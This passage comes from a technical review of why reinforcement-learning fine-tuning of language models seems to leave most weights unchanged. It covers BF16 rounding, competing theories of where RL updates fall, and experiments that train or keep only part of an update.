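A non-zero gradient can be too small to matter. A gradient of $10^{-12}$ counts as non-zero, but it is so far below $\epsilon$ that Adam would turn it into a step about ten thousand times smaller than $\eta$. The 32-bit count also includes minute changes, because neighboring FP32 values near 0.02 are only about 0.0000000019 apart. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a decay coefficient of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.000001, it would change a 32-bit weight near 0.02 even if the gradient were exactly zero.

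Miahi and Belilovsky switched off weight decay and counted the gradients directly, so weight decay can't explain their result. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that training reaches nearly all the weights. They provide much less information about how evenly training spreads the changes across the weights. Measuring that would require knowing how the sizes of the changes are distributed.

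### Training in 32-bit, and the objection to blaming rounding

If BF16 causes the sparsity, training entirely in 32-bit should remove it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this in *RL's Razor* while investigating why RL forgets less than SFT. They had first seen sparse updates when training in BF16. The same training in 32-bit produced models with identical performance and no sparsity in their updates.

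This is strong evidence that RL can work without leaving most weights unchanged, but it doesn't show that all the changes matter equally.

Zhu and colleagues accept that BF16 makes updates look sparser but deny that rounding alone explains the pattern. The training software they used kept the optimizer's running averages in 32-bit, so small gradients could accumulate. They argue that many weights still looked unchanged at the end because RL consistently changes certain regions of the network more than others, and BF16 hides the smaller changes. They attribute this unevenness to the geometry of the pretrained model.

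They are right that rounding doesn't determine where the large changes fall. But a simple calculation shows that undirected movement would also produce sparsity, so their stronger claim, that sparsity requires a consistent bias in the updates, doesn't follow.

Suppose every weight takes 1,200 steps of 0.000001, each up or down at random. The learning rate and the number of steps match one of Zhu and colleagues' own training recipes. Random steps mostly cancel, and the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of their number:

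$$\sqrt{1200} \times 0.000001 \approx 0.000035.$$

A weight near 0.02 needs to move 0.000061 before its BF16 value changes, so about 92% of such weights would stay unchanged. Near 0.005, where BF16 values are a quarter as far apart, about 34% would. A mix of weights of these sizes would give an overall sparsity well within the range of published RL models, even though nothing in this hypothetical training run directs updates to particular parts of the network.

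Real training differs from a random walk because some weights must move in a consistent direction for the model to learn. The calculation shows only that a high share of unchanged weights is not evidence that updates favor particular regions. Evidence for the geometric theory must come from where the changes occur, after accounting for weight size.

### One step and a whole run

The 99% figures describe a single step, or a single update of the copy that generates answers, and far more weights change over a whole run. Miahi and Belilovsky found that the share of unchanged weights was about 99% over one step, above 98% over eight steps and above 97% over 32. The share left unchanged over a whole run can therefore be below 40%, as it is in some published RL models, even with 99% sparsity at every step.

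The total number of changed weights grows more slowly when updates keep changing the same ones. Hu and colleagues measured what share of the positions changed in each update had also changed in an earlier one. In the typical matrix, this share rose from about half at the start to about three quarters by the tenth update, when around a quarter of the changed positions were still new.

Hu and colleagues interpret the recurrence as a sign of a persistent "hot" set of weights. Small weights would also produce some recurrence, as they would between separate runs. A weight whose master copy sits near the midpoint between two adjacent BF16 values would too, because slight movements back and forth can flip its BF16 value repeatedly. It would then appear to be among the most active weights in the network even though its master copy hardly moved.

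Sparsity over a whole run depends on how each weight's net movement compares with half the gap between neighboring values in the number format. The learning rate and the number of steps limit how far a weight can move, and how much of that distance it covers depends on how consistently the updates push it in one direction. Comparing the sparsity of two methods after different numbers of steps is therefore unfair.

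### Does RL add anything beyond its low learning rate?

The learning rate could have a very large effect. If the steps in the random walk above are made five times larger, to 0.000005, the median rate for the published SFT models, the share of weights near 0.02 that stay unchanged drops from 92% to about 28%. That drop equals a large part of the usual difference between RL and SFT.

The rounding mechanism also applies to SFT. Even at the median SFT rate, the threshold of $256\eta$ is only about 0.0013, and most weights in the models that Miahi and Belilovsky measured are much larger. BF16 rounding should therefore erase most single-step weight updates in SFT. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examined SFT on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and found that the fraction of the update that survives rounding grows with the learning rate.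 It conjectures that the best learning rates for BF16 training without a master copy are still low enough for rounding to suppress part of each update.

None of the studies discussed so far counts unchanged weights in SFT and RL runs matched on learning rate, number of steps and number format. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) comes closest, using the same learning rate and amount of data for SFT and RL over a single pass. SFT still changed the weights by much larger amounts.

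This suggests that the learning rate explains only part of the difference. Adam's steps have roughly the same maximum size in SFT and RL, so the larger total change in SFT probably means that its steps pointed in more consistent directions. This is plausible because similar example answers in SFT keep pushing the weights in similar directions, whereas the gradient in RL depends on which answers the model samples and how they score. Noisier gradients would cancel more often, leaving the weights closer to where they started.

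But this explanation is a guess, and the experiment doesn't rule out others. Equal amounts of data don't guarantee equal numbers of optimizer steps, since an RL program can sample several answers to each prompt and split them into several batches. The comparison also measures the size of the changes, not the share of weights that stayed the same in BF16. In a fully matched test, SFT would probably still change more weights than RL, though by a smaller margin than in the published checkpoints.

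### What "untouched" can still mean

Training moved nearly all the weights in the runs that researchers have logged, but in many BF16 files weights appear untouched because rounding removed the small changes. A model that runs in BF16 uses only the rounded weights, so changes that exist only in the master copy don't affect its answers. If the developer publishes only the BF16 version, those changes are lost, and anyone who downloads the models from before and after a stage of safety training has the complete difference between them in the weights that visibly changed.

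Which weights appear changed, however, depends partly on the export method. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* proposes replacing ordinary rounding with stochastic rounding, which picks one of the two neighboring values at random, with probabilities based on how close each one is. A weight that has moved a tenth of the way to the next BF16 value would then appear changed in about one export out of ten.

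Exporting the same master copy twice in this way would produce two sets of changed weights that match each other poorly. The two models would probably still behave almost identically, because the rounding errors average out over many weights. If the master copy had learned to decline harmful requests, both exports would probably decline them too.

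## Theories of where RL changes a model

Rounding determines which weight changes become visible, but it can't explain which changes training makes. Three theories address this. The first concerns how far RL moves a model's answers, the second where the updates fall among the pretrained weights, and the third how much information a reward contains. They are easy to confuse because all three suggest that RL changes a model less than SFT does.

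### The nearest successful policy

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that, of all the ways to succeed at a task, RL tends to find the one closest to what the model already does. Their theorem covers rewards of 0 or 1. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy before training, $P^*$ the set of policies that always earn a reward of 1, and $\Pi$ the set of policies the model can represent. According to the theorem, policy gradient, the basic method behind PPO and GRPO, converges to

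$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Suppose a model can give four answers, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and only B and D are correct. Always answering B would succeed, as would always answering D or any mixture of the two. To find the nearest of these policies, drop the wrong answers and rescale the correct ones to add up to 1. B and D have a total probability of 0.35, so B gets 0.3/0.35 = 0.857 and D gets 0.143. The distance from the starting policy, in nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), is

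$$0.857 \log\frac{0.857}{0.3} + 0.143 \log\frac{0.143}{0.05} = \log\frac{1}{0.35} \approx 1.05.$$

SFT on a teacher that always answers D pulls the model toward a policy with a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.05) \approx 3.0$ nats from the original model. Both policies are always correct, but this one gives no probability to B, which the original model favored.

The proof treats training as two alternating steps. The first keeps only the correct answers, in their current proportions, and the second fits the model to the result. To show that this converges to $\pi^\dagger$, Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the set of answers is finite and that the policy class is an exponential family, in which every policy gives every answer some probability. They also assume that the class contains a policy that always succeeds, and that each fitting step is exact or has errors with a finite sum. Taken literally,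 a policy that always succeeds can't belong to this class, because it would give wrong answers no probability, so it has to be a limit that training approaches.

The assumption about fitting errors matters more. Suppose the example model has one adjustable raw score per answer. Plain policy gradient raises a correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so B's score at first rises six times as fast as D's, and B's lead keeps growing. Solving the equations for very small steps shows that when the model reaches 99% accuracy, it outputs B about 98% of the time and D less than 1%. Training ends at B alone, which is 1.20 nats from the starting model. One gradient step per batch leaves the fit unfinished, and in this example the errors add up without limit. The result is still far closer than 3.0 nats, but it isn't the nearest policy.

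Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't form an exponential family, and they offer the theorem to explain a tendency. Their experiments support the tendency. On a set of chemistry questions, GRPO and a variant that learns only from correct answers both reached the same accuracy as SFT with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model. SimPO, which trains on fixed answers, behaved more like SFT. The learning rates they tried for the two groups overlapped, so the usual tenfold gap in learning rates probably doesn't explain the difference.

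This advantage comes from the source of the answers, so it isn't exclusive to RL. Rejection sampling followed by SFT aims at exactly the reweighted policy in the example.

The nearest successful policy can also be far from the starting model. If D were the only correct answer, the theorem's solution would be 3.0 nats away, as far as copying the teacher. A model that declines a certain harmful request 1% of the time must move at least 4.6 nats to always decline it, whatever the training method, and RL can at most choose the nearest way of declining.

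The theorem minimizes the divergence from the new policy to the old one, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that the divergence from the old policy to the new one best predicts forgetting. In the example, this second divergence is infinite for every policy that is always right, because all of them give answer A a probability of zero.

The theorem doesn't limit how much the weights change, which weights change, or which weights the new behavior depends on. For example, reordering the neurons inside a layer, along with their connections, changes almost every weight in the affected matrices but leaves every answer the same, so the KL divergence is zero.

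### The Three-Gate Theory

Zhu and colleagues' Three-Gate Theory describes how RL changes the weights themselves. First, a limit on KL divergence restricts how far each RL step can move the policy. The geometry of the pretrained weights then steers the step away from the model's most influential directions. Finally, BF16 rounding hides the smallest changes.

The first gate doesn't require an explicit KL penalty. Clipping, the rule that stops PPO from pushing an answer's probability too far in one step, also keeps the divergence small when steps are small. To turn this into a limit on the weights, Zhu and colleagues use curvature, which measures how quickly the model's answers change as its weights move. For a small step, the KL divergence is about half the curvature times the squared distance. If a layer may use at most $\delta_W$ of divergence, and the curvature is at least $\mu_W$ in every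 direction the update can take, then

$$\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F \le \sqrt{\frac{2\delta_W}{\mu_W}}.$$

The left side is the square root of the sum of squared changes to the matrix. With $\delta_W = 0.0001$ and $\mu_W = 1$, the update can be at most 0.014. If $\mu_W$ is 0.0001, the bound rises to 1.4. Zhu and colleagues think measuring curvature directly in large reasoning models would take too much computation, so it is hard to know how tight the bound is in practice.

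The second bound concerns singular directions. Any weight matrix can be broken into pairs of an input direction and an output direction, each pair with a strength called its singular value. The pairs with the largest values do most to shape the matrix's output. Let $\gamma_k$ be the gap between the $k$-th singular value and the next one, and $\theta$ the largest angle by which the space of the top $k$ directions rotates. Then

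$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_2}{\gamma_k} \le \frac{1}{\gamma_k}\sqrt{\frac{2\delta_W}{\mu_W}},$$

where $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_2$ is the update's own largest singular value. An update of size 0.01 and a gap of 0.5 limit the rotation to about 1.1 degrees. If the gap is also 0.01, the bound allows 90 degrees and so rules nothing out. A related result limits the change in each singular value to $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_2$.

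### Do the bounds apply only to RL?

The rotation bound comes from a general 1972 theorem about matrices and holds for any update of the same size. A supervised step obeys both bounds if it moves the policy as little as an RL step does, under the same curvature. *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT* (2026) applies this logic to models that control robots. Its method gives less weight to training examples that have low probability under the model, which limits the updates and imitates the sparsity of PPO within ordinary supervised training.

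The bounds also apply to one step at a time, so they don't guarantee a small total change. Over 1,000 steps, the allowed movement can grow a thousandfold if the steps point the same way. In a run without a KL penalty, Zhu and colleagues found that the divergence from the starting model rose steadily.

A bigger gap in the argument is that the bounds limit how far an update goes without determining its direction. Zhu and colleagues argue that a KL limit naturally favors low-curvature directions, since the model can move further along them before its answers change. This is true of what the limit permits, but the gradient chooses among the permitted moves. For plain policy gradient, let $g$ be the gradient, $v$ any direction of length 1, $A$ the advantage and $F$ the matrix of curvatures (the Fisher information). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

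$$|v^\top g| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[A^2]}\,\sqrt{v^\top F v}.$$

The gradient must therefore be weak wherever curvature is low, and it is zero in directions that don't change the answers. If anything, this works against the second gate. Adam enlarges small gradients, which may partly undo the effect, so we can only find out where the updates go by measuring them.

Zhu and colleagues measured this by comparing released models before and after training. RL barely rotated the main singular directions and left the singular values almost unchanged, while SFT altered both much more. The same was true of two Qwen3-14B models with similar mathematical ability. The pattern also appeared in versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with DPO and SimPO to follow instructions. This gives some support for applying the findings to safety training, which often uses such methods. But the result is harder for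 the theory to explain, because these methods can learn from fixed answers and the theory attributes the first gate to on-policy sampling.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers weakens the case for steering. *ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compared RL's effect on the singular values with that of a random update of the same size. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, only 4,096 of the 16.8 million independent directions of change alter the singular values to a first approximation, so even a random update hardly affects them. On a scale where a random update scores 1, the averages for each type of matrix in a long RL run ranged from 1.02 to 1.35, so RL wasn't avoiding changes to the singular values.

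The preceding SFT stage scored between 89 and 1,364, so SFT is the unusual case. Weight decay could account for part of the difference, though it's hard to say how much. The SFT stage shrank the singular values substantially, and shrinking every weight in proportion, as weight decay does, changes only the singular values. The two stages also started from different models, since RL began where SFT ended.

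The amount of rotation may also depend on the RL recipe. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models LoRA training mathematically and finds that subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, increases the rotation of the output directions at a low learning rate. This effect shrinks as the learning rate rises.

*ISO* also reports a causal test, in which Zhu and colleagues restored the old singular values after RL but kept the new directions. The model retained most of what it had learned, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the step undid only about 3% of the total weight change. They also trained a 1.7-billion-weight model with its singular values fixed throughout, and it reached an average accuracy of 29.4%, against 29.6% when the singular values could change too. RL can evidently teach new behavior without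 changing singular values, but the behavior could still depend on nearly any other kind of weight change.

### Does RL avoid principal weights?

Curvature takes a lot of computation to measure, so Zhu and colleagues use principal weights as a substitute. To find them, they rebuild a weight matrix from only its strongest singular directions and mark the positions with the largest entries. Earlier work had found that disturbing these weights sharply reduces a model's reasoning ability. RL's visible changes, which favor small weights, fell on principal weights less often than they would by chance.

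In *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurements on Qwen3-8B and added on-policy distillation, in which the student model generates the training answers. The distillation and RL runs started from the same SFT model and used the same mathematics prompts and learning rate.

| Training method | Learning rate | Training steps | Weights unchanged | Visible changes that fell on the smallest 30% of weights |
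|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.00001, falling to 0.000001 | 5,375 | 8.1% | 31.9% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.000001 | 299 | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| RL (GRPO) | 0.000001 | 1,023 | 77.2% | 73.5% |

Both SFT and RL changed small weights more often than others. The overlaps imply that SFT visibly changed roughly 99% of the smallest weights and 90% of the rest, while RL changed about 68% and 11%. The last column obscures this pattern for SFT because SFT changed about 93% of the weights in this comparison, so its figure could not have exceeded about 32%. The near-chance overlap after SFT also doesn't support Zhu and colleagues' claim that SFT targets principal weights, since a method that changes nearly every weight will always overlap with any given set about as often as chance predicts.

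Avoiding principal weights doesn't require a reward either. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) found that 4.98% of the visible changes from on-policy distillation fell on principal weights, compared with the 10% expected by chance. SFT and distillation on fixed answers stayed much closer to chance.

Rounding could produce much of this pattern without any steering, because principal weights tend to be large. In the random walk considered earlier, a weight near 0.005 would be far more likely to visibly change than one near 0.02. If most principal weights were near 0.02 and most other weights near 0.005, RL would seem to avoid principal weights even though it moved both groups equally.

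Zhu and colleagues partly recognize this, and attribute the preference for small weights to how easily small weights change. When they removed small weights from the principal set, the overlap dropped further. But the remaining principal weights are large, and rounding hides changes to large weights most effectively, so rounding alone would be expected to cause this drop. A better test would compare principal and non-principal weights of equal size, or measure the changes in the 32-bit master copy.

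Hu and colleagues use the Three-Gate Theory to explain their own sparsity figures. Their work adds little support for the second gate, because they conclude that sparsity results from small steps and low precision, which would be enough to produce it without any steering.

### The rotation experiment

The strongest evidence for steering is supposed to come from an intervention in which Zhu and colleagues rewrote parts of two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. In an attention layer, one matrix produces values that another matrix later turns into the layer's output. In layers 20 and 25, they rotated the first matrix's output and adjusted the second matrix to match, which left each layer's output the same. In layer 20 they also reordered the attention heads, the parallel units in an attention layer.

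They then trained the rewritten model with RL and checked which weights changed. In the rewritten layers, the overlap with the weights changed in an ordinary run fell to about chance level, while in the untouched layers it stayed high. Zhu and colleagues call this strong causal evidence that the pretrained geometry is the source of the pattern. *Why RL Updates Look Sparse*, an earlier workshop version, calls it proof in its abstract.

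The rotation experiment shows that the positions of the changes depend on the basis in which the pretrained weights are written. This causal finding rules out the idea that certain positions are special regardless of the values they contain. It doesn't show that curvature or singular directions influence where the updates occur, because the rotation also changes the sizes of individual weights.

Rotating two neighboring weights of 0.02 and 0.0005 by 45 degrees turns them into about 0.0145 and 0.0138. Before the rotation, the second weight had to move only 0.0000019 for its BF16 value to change. Afterward, it must move 0.000031, sixteen times as far. Rotating a whole matrix puts the small weights in new places, and the visible changes would move with them even if RL applied random updates everywhere.

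Adam scales the step for each weight separately, so after a rotation it generally produces a different update rather than a rotated copy of the old one. Reordering the heads keeps every weight's size but moves the weights to new positions, so a comparison by position would find little overlap even if RL changed exactly the same connections.

The rotation also preserves most of what the theory means by geometry. Rotating a matrix does not change its singular values, the gaps between them or the size of any given update, which are the quantities in the theory's bounds. The experiment therefore changed the size of individual weights, which matters for rounding, but preserved the quantities that, under the theory, determine where updates occur. Repeating it with 32-bit measurements, and rotating the resulting update back before comparing, would be much more informative.

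For now, the Three-Gate Theory explains well why small updates in BF16 look sparse. Its claim about which positions change is plausible, but the effect of position has not been well separated from that of weight size. Even if that claim is right, the weights that change may not be the ones a learned behavior depends on.

### How much information a reward provides

The third theory starts from the training signal. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, point out that a yes-or-no reward carries at most one bit of information per answer. If the model succeeds with probability $r$, the average information is

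$$H(r) = -r \log_2 r - (1-r)\log_2(1-r).$$

This equals 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, but only 0.29 bits when it succeeds 5% of the time, because failure is then easy to predict. Scoring $k$ answers to a prompt provides at most $k$ bits.

A demonstration can contain far more information than a reward. One measure of this information is the number of bits needed to encode the demonstration using the model's own probabilities, $-\log_2 \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. If an answer has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, that comes to 200 bits. Many of those bits encode wording and other details that don't affect whether the answer is right, but the SFT loss doesn't distinguish them from the useful ones. In RL, the features that make answers succeed correlate with the reward, and the rest should average out over many samples. Morris and colleagues therefore expect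 RL to need less capacity than SFT, and they found that a model learned much more from RL than from SFT when training could adjust only 13 parameters.

Shen and colleagues' comparison of distillation with RL is another test, since a teacher that scores every token gives much more information than a single reward. With the same starting model and learning rate, distillation visibly changed about 48% of the weights and RL about 23%, even though RL ran for more steps. Distillation's total change was also larger, but it wasn't spread over noticeably more directions. Both methods ended with similar stable rank, a measure that compares an update's total squared size with the share in its strongest direction. When Shen and colleagues randomly discarded three quarters of the teacher's token scores, the update's size changed more than its shape.

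These results fit the idea that a richer signal produces a larger change. They also fit the simpler explanation suggested for SFT, that more consistent steps cancel each other out less.

The argument doesn't fully explain why as few as 13 numbers are enough. Morris and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems, with four answers to each and three passes through the data. At one bit per answer, the 90,000 answers could provide up to 90,000 bits of reward, while 13 BF16 numbers can store only 208 bits. The one-bit limit would therefore allow a much larger update. The task must have required very little new information, probably because the model could already do most of the necessary reasoning.

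A low-information reward can also cause a large, noisy weight change. The reward only scales the update, whose direction depends on the whole text of the sampled answer, including its irrelevant parts. *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026) finds that RL gradients have a much lower signal-to-noise ratio than SFT gradients. The noise averages out slowly, so a run may leave small, useless changes in nearly every weight. The information argument therefore limits how much the weights need to store about the task, but not how far they move or which of them change.

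### Why none of the theories implies another

Suppose again that only answer D is correct. Each reward still provides at most one bit, but the nearest successful policy is 3.0 nats away, so a signal with little information can require a large change in behavior. Limits on each step also don't ensure that the final policy is the nearest successful one, because supervised training on a teacher that always answers D could reach the same distant policy in many steps that each satisfy the Three-Gate bounds.

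The 13-number experiment separates the information argument from the theory about position. Those numbers don't correspond to 13 weights. Each controls a fixed pattern of changes across whole matrices, built from the matrices' strongest singular directions. RL can therefore succeed inside the dominant directions that, according to the Three-Gate Theory, it tends to avoid. That doesn't refute a claim about where unrestricted RL usually goes, but it does mean that RL has no general need to stay away from them.

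Suppose a single number of this kind, which controls a fixed change to every layer, made the model decline harmful requests. The behavior would take very little information to specify, but it would not be confined to a small set of weights. Anyone who knew the fixed change could still remove the behavior by subtracting that change from the weights.

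## Experiments that train or keep only part of the change

Researchers can test which weight changes matter by freezing some weights during training or discarding part of a finished update. If the model still shows the trained behavior, the remaining changes are sufficient for it, though a different set might also have been sufficient.

### Retraining only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned a model normally and recorded which weights had changed by the end. They then retrained from the same starting model, with the same data and settings, but updated only those weights. They tried this with DPO on a Tulu 3 8B model and with PRIME on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

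The retrained models did at least as well as the originals. The average DPO score on five reasoning tests rose from 40.3 to 41.9. The PRIME score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 69.8 to 72.2, a difference of 12 correct answers, which is small enough to be chance. The retrained weights were also close to the original ones, with 94.0% matching to within 0.00001 for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. All the weights in both models matched to within 0.0001.

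These percentages need a baseline. The frozen weights match by construction, because the second run kept them at the values where the first run had left them. In the released Tulu 3 8B DPO model, 81.4% of the weights are unchanged under the same tolerance. If the figure was similar here, the starting model already agreed with the fully trained one on about 81% of the weights before any retraining. Retraining then brought about two thirds of the rest into line:

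$$\frac{94.0 - 81.4}{100 - 81.4} \approx 68\%.$$

Agreement within 0.0001 is even weaker evidence. Both runs used a learning rate of 0.0000005, at which a weight needs 200 full-size steps in one direction to move that far. Many weights would therefore pass this test whatever the training did.

Rounding also makes the similar scores almost inevitable. The DPO run used BF16 mixed precision, so freezing a weight whose BF16 value never changes should make almost no difference. Freezing matters mainly for weights whose BF16 values changed during the first run but returned to their starting values by the end. These were about 8% of all weights in the PRIME run with 21 saved checkpoints.

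The experiment therefore shows that the model doesn't need those temporary changes. It doesn't show that a random set of weights of the same size would work less well, because Mukherjee and colleagues report no such run. They also identified their set from the finished run, so a developer couldn't use this method to choose in advance which weights to train.

### Choosing the weights in advance

Zhu and colleagues avoided the second problem by choosing weights from the pretrained model alone. They used the 1.5-billion-weight model from which DeepScaleR started, and compared ordinary RL with runs that could change only one of these sets:

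- the half of the weights that rank highest as principal weights
- the other half
- the smallest weights
- all non-principal weights plus the smallest principal ones, about 70% of the total
- a random set with as many weights in each layer as the 70% set

During training they tracked the KL divergence from the starting model to see how closely each restricted run followed the unrestricted one. The run confined to principal weights did worst, as its divergence rose slowly and its accuracy was much lower. The run confined to the 70% set followed the unrestricted run most closely and reached comparable accuracy.

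The choice of weights seems to matter, since the 70% set also followed ordinary training more closely than the random set did. But 70% of the weights is too large a set to call localized, and rounding could again explain why principal weights did badly. Principal weights tend to be large, and a model that can train only its large weights will start slowly regardless of where those weights are. Repeating the test with 32-bit weights throughout would show how much of the principal weights' disadvantage remains.

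A much smaller set can be enough in robotics. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained such models one layer at a time. Its main model has 18 layers for language and images and another 18 for generating movements. On five simulated tasks, the model began with success rates of 40% to 60%, and training a single late movement layer worked about as well as training all 36 layers. On a real robot, the single-layer and fully trained models both succeeded in all 30 trials on each of three tasks.

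Training any of several layers worked, so it is hard to argue that the skill belongs in one of them. On one task, training a single movement layer gave a final success rate between 88.0% and 95.3%, depending on the layer. The choice mattered more among the language layers, where the success rate ranged from 48.7% to 92.9%. Training one layer also shifted attention in later layers, even though their weights were frozen, because their inputs had changed. The new behavior therefore relied on much of the unchanged network.

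This is only indirect evidence about RL, because the robot model learned by imitating past actions rather than from the reward itself. Two other networks had helped choose those actions, and both networks kept training in full. This setup is closer to SFT on filtered answers than to GRPO.

### Gradient descent without Adam

The choice of optimizer can greatly change how many weights training alters, with little effect on what the model learns. Plain gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight by the learning rate times its gradient, without Adam's running averages, and has a reputation for training language models poorly. *Do We Need Adam?*, which shares some authors with the retraining experiment, tested SGD in RL and found that it performed about as well as AdamW. The table gives results for GRPO, with scores averaged over six reasoning tests.

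| Model and training tasks | Score, AdamW | Score, SGD | Weights changed, AdamW | Weights changed, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 69.5 | 70.0 | 8.70% | 0.01% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 58.2 | 56.8 | 8.91% | 0.06% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, synthetic programming-style tasks | 57.1 | 56.5 | 13.31% | 0.16% |

The paper reports that SGD changed 0.02% to 0.46% of the weights across all its experiments, although its table gives 0.01% for one model. In the three cases above, AdamW changed roughly 80 to 900 times as many weights as SGD for similar scores. The number of changed weights therefore can't depend only on the skill a model has learned.

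Much of the difference comes from step size and rounding. The learning rates for SGD (0.1) and AdamW (0.000001) aren't comparable, because AdamW divides each step by the typical size of the weight's recent gradients. In one run, this gave most weights an effective learning rate between 1 and 10, so SGD's steps would have been 10 to 100 times smaller.

The same figures imply typical gradients of 0.0000001 to 0.000001. Even at the top of that range, 270 SGD steps in one direction would move a weight by only 0.000027, less than half the change required to alter the BF16 value of a weight near 0.02. SGD can therefore change the BF16 values only of weights that are small or have unusually large gradients.

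The paper counts changes with a fixed tolerance of 0.00001, which misses small changes to small weights. Because SGD's steps are small, a large share of its visible changes may fall below the tolerance. The model still computes its answers with those changes, so 0.02% may greatly understate how many altered weights contribute. One could test this by restoring the original value of every weight counted as unchanged and checking whether the scores hold.

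Even if the count is right, 0.02% of an 8-billion-weight model is 1.6 million weights, and SGD spread its changes across all the layers. SGD's update was more compact than AdamW's in another sense, since for Qwen3-8B it took about 70% fewer singular directions to account for 99% of the update's squared size.

*Do We Need Adam?* also offers some evidence on why SFT changes weights more than RL does at equal learning rates. At step 50 of two Qwen3-1.7B runs with the same AdamW settings, the cosine similarity between the current gradient and the average of earlier ones was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in RL. This fits the explanation that SFT updates keep moving the weights in similar directions, while RL's noisier updates cancel out. But 0.997 is surprisingly high for gradients from different batches, and it comes from a single step, so the measurement needs repeating.

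### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris and colleagues restricted training much further, using a method they call TinyLoRA. It updates a weight matrix $W$ by

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top.$$

The matrices $U$ and $V$ hold the strongest output and input directions of $W$, and $\Sigma$ holds their singular values. Each $P_i$ is a small, fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$. If there is only one $v_i$, doubling it doubles the change to every entry of $W$.

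Several matrices can share the same trained numbers, so 13 numbers can together alter billions of weights in Qwen2.5-7B. The model has 28 layers with seven adaptable matrices each, or 196 in total, so each number affects at least 15 matrices on average.

On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, the model scored 76% before fine-tuning. Training 13 parameters with GRPO, an RL method, raised the score to 91%, while training the same number with SFT raised it to 83%. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% for RL and 84% for SFT. Training a single parameter with RL raised the score by about four points. SFT worked best with at least a million trained parameters.

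Some of RL's gain on GSM8K may reflect answer style or format. In a second set of experiments with different settings, the same model scored 88.2% before training, and training 13 numbers raised this only to 91.8%. The results across six tests, most of them harder, are more convincing. Training 13 numbers raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, which reached 55.2%. Training 196 numbers raised it to 53.2%, or 87% of the full gain.

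Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and had to change only its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Their Llama models usually needed about ten times as many trained numbers as the Qwen models, and one Llama model barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers. They note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. All their tests were in mathematics, so the result may not extend to skills that a model mostly lacks.

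The comparison with SFT also mixes two differences. RL used a reward and trained on answers the model wrote itself, while the SFT runs used answers from a data set. Training the same 13 numbers by SFT on the model's own correct answers would show whether RL's advantage comes from the reward or from the source of the answers. If it comes from the source, filtered self-training might need as few numbers as RL.

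*LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) tested a less extreme restriction and found that rank-one LoRA can match full fine-tuning in RL. For Llama 3 8B, that means training about 3 million parameters. The resulting update is dense and low-rank, whereas an ordinary RL update is sparse and high-rank, so RL can work without either sparsity or high rank.

### The trouble with dominant directions

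TinyLoRA's success is hard to reconcile with the view that RL should avoid a matrix's dominant directions. Morris and colleagues confined every update in their main experiments to the two strongest singular directions of each matrix. Allowing more directions made the results worse.

Zhu and colleagues report apparently opposite evidence from PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts its two thin matrices from the strongest singular directions. They tested it at three learning rates on the same 1.5-billion-weight model as before and on a 3-billion-weight Llama model. PiSSA showed no clear gain over ordinary LoRA, and at the higher rates it often collapsed early. They conclude that forcing RL into these directions makes it unstable.

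Step size may explain the collapse better than direction does. In ordinary LoRA, one of the thin matrices starts at zero, so their product changes slowly at first. PiSSA's thin matrices start large because they contain the square roots of the largest singular values, so a step of the same size in them can change the full weight matrix much more. To show that direction is the cause, a study would have to compare the two methods at equal-sized changes to the full matrix.

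### Keeping part of a finished update

Discarding parts of an update after training shows more directly which parts the model uses. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to Foresee* for models trained with RL or on-policy distillation. Restoring the original embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, had almost no effect on reasoning. They also added the update to one group of neighboring layers at a time. The middle layers gave the largest gains, and changes to the MLP matrices, which process each token separately, mattered more than changes to attention.

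This is better evidence of location than the counts, which were about even across layers. RL made sizeable changes to the first and last layers, but those changes did little for reasoning on their own. However, the middle third of a network is a large region, and a change that does little alone may matter in combination with others.

Cai and colleagues also kept only the strongest singular directions of the update. With 10% of the directions, the models reached over 95% of the fully trained models' reasoning scores. Part of that score was already there before training, so the share of the improvement recovered is lower. In one 1.5-billion-weight model, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 40.3% with the strongest 10% of directions, but only to about 30% with the weakest half.

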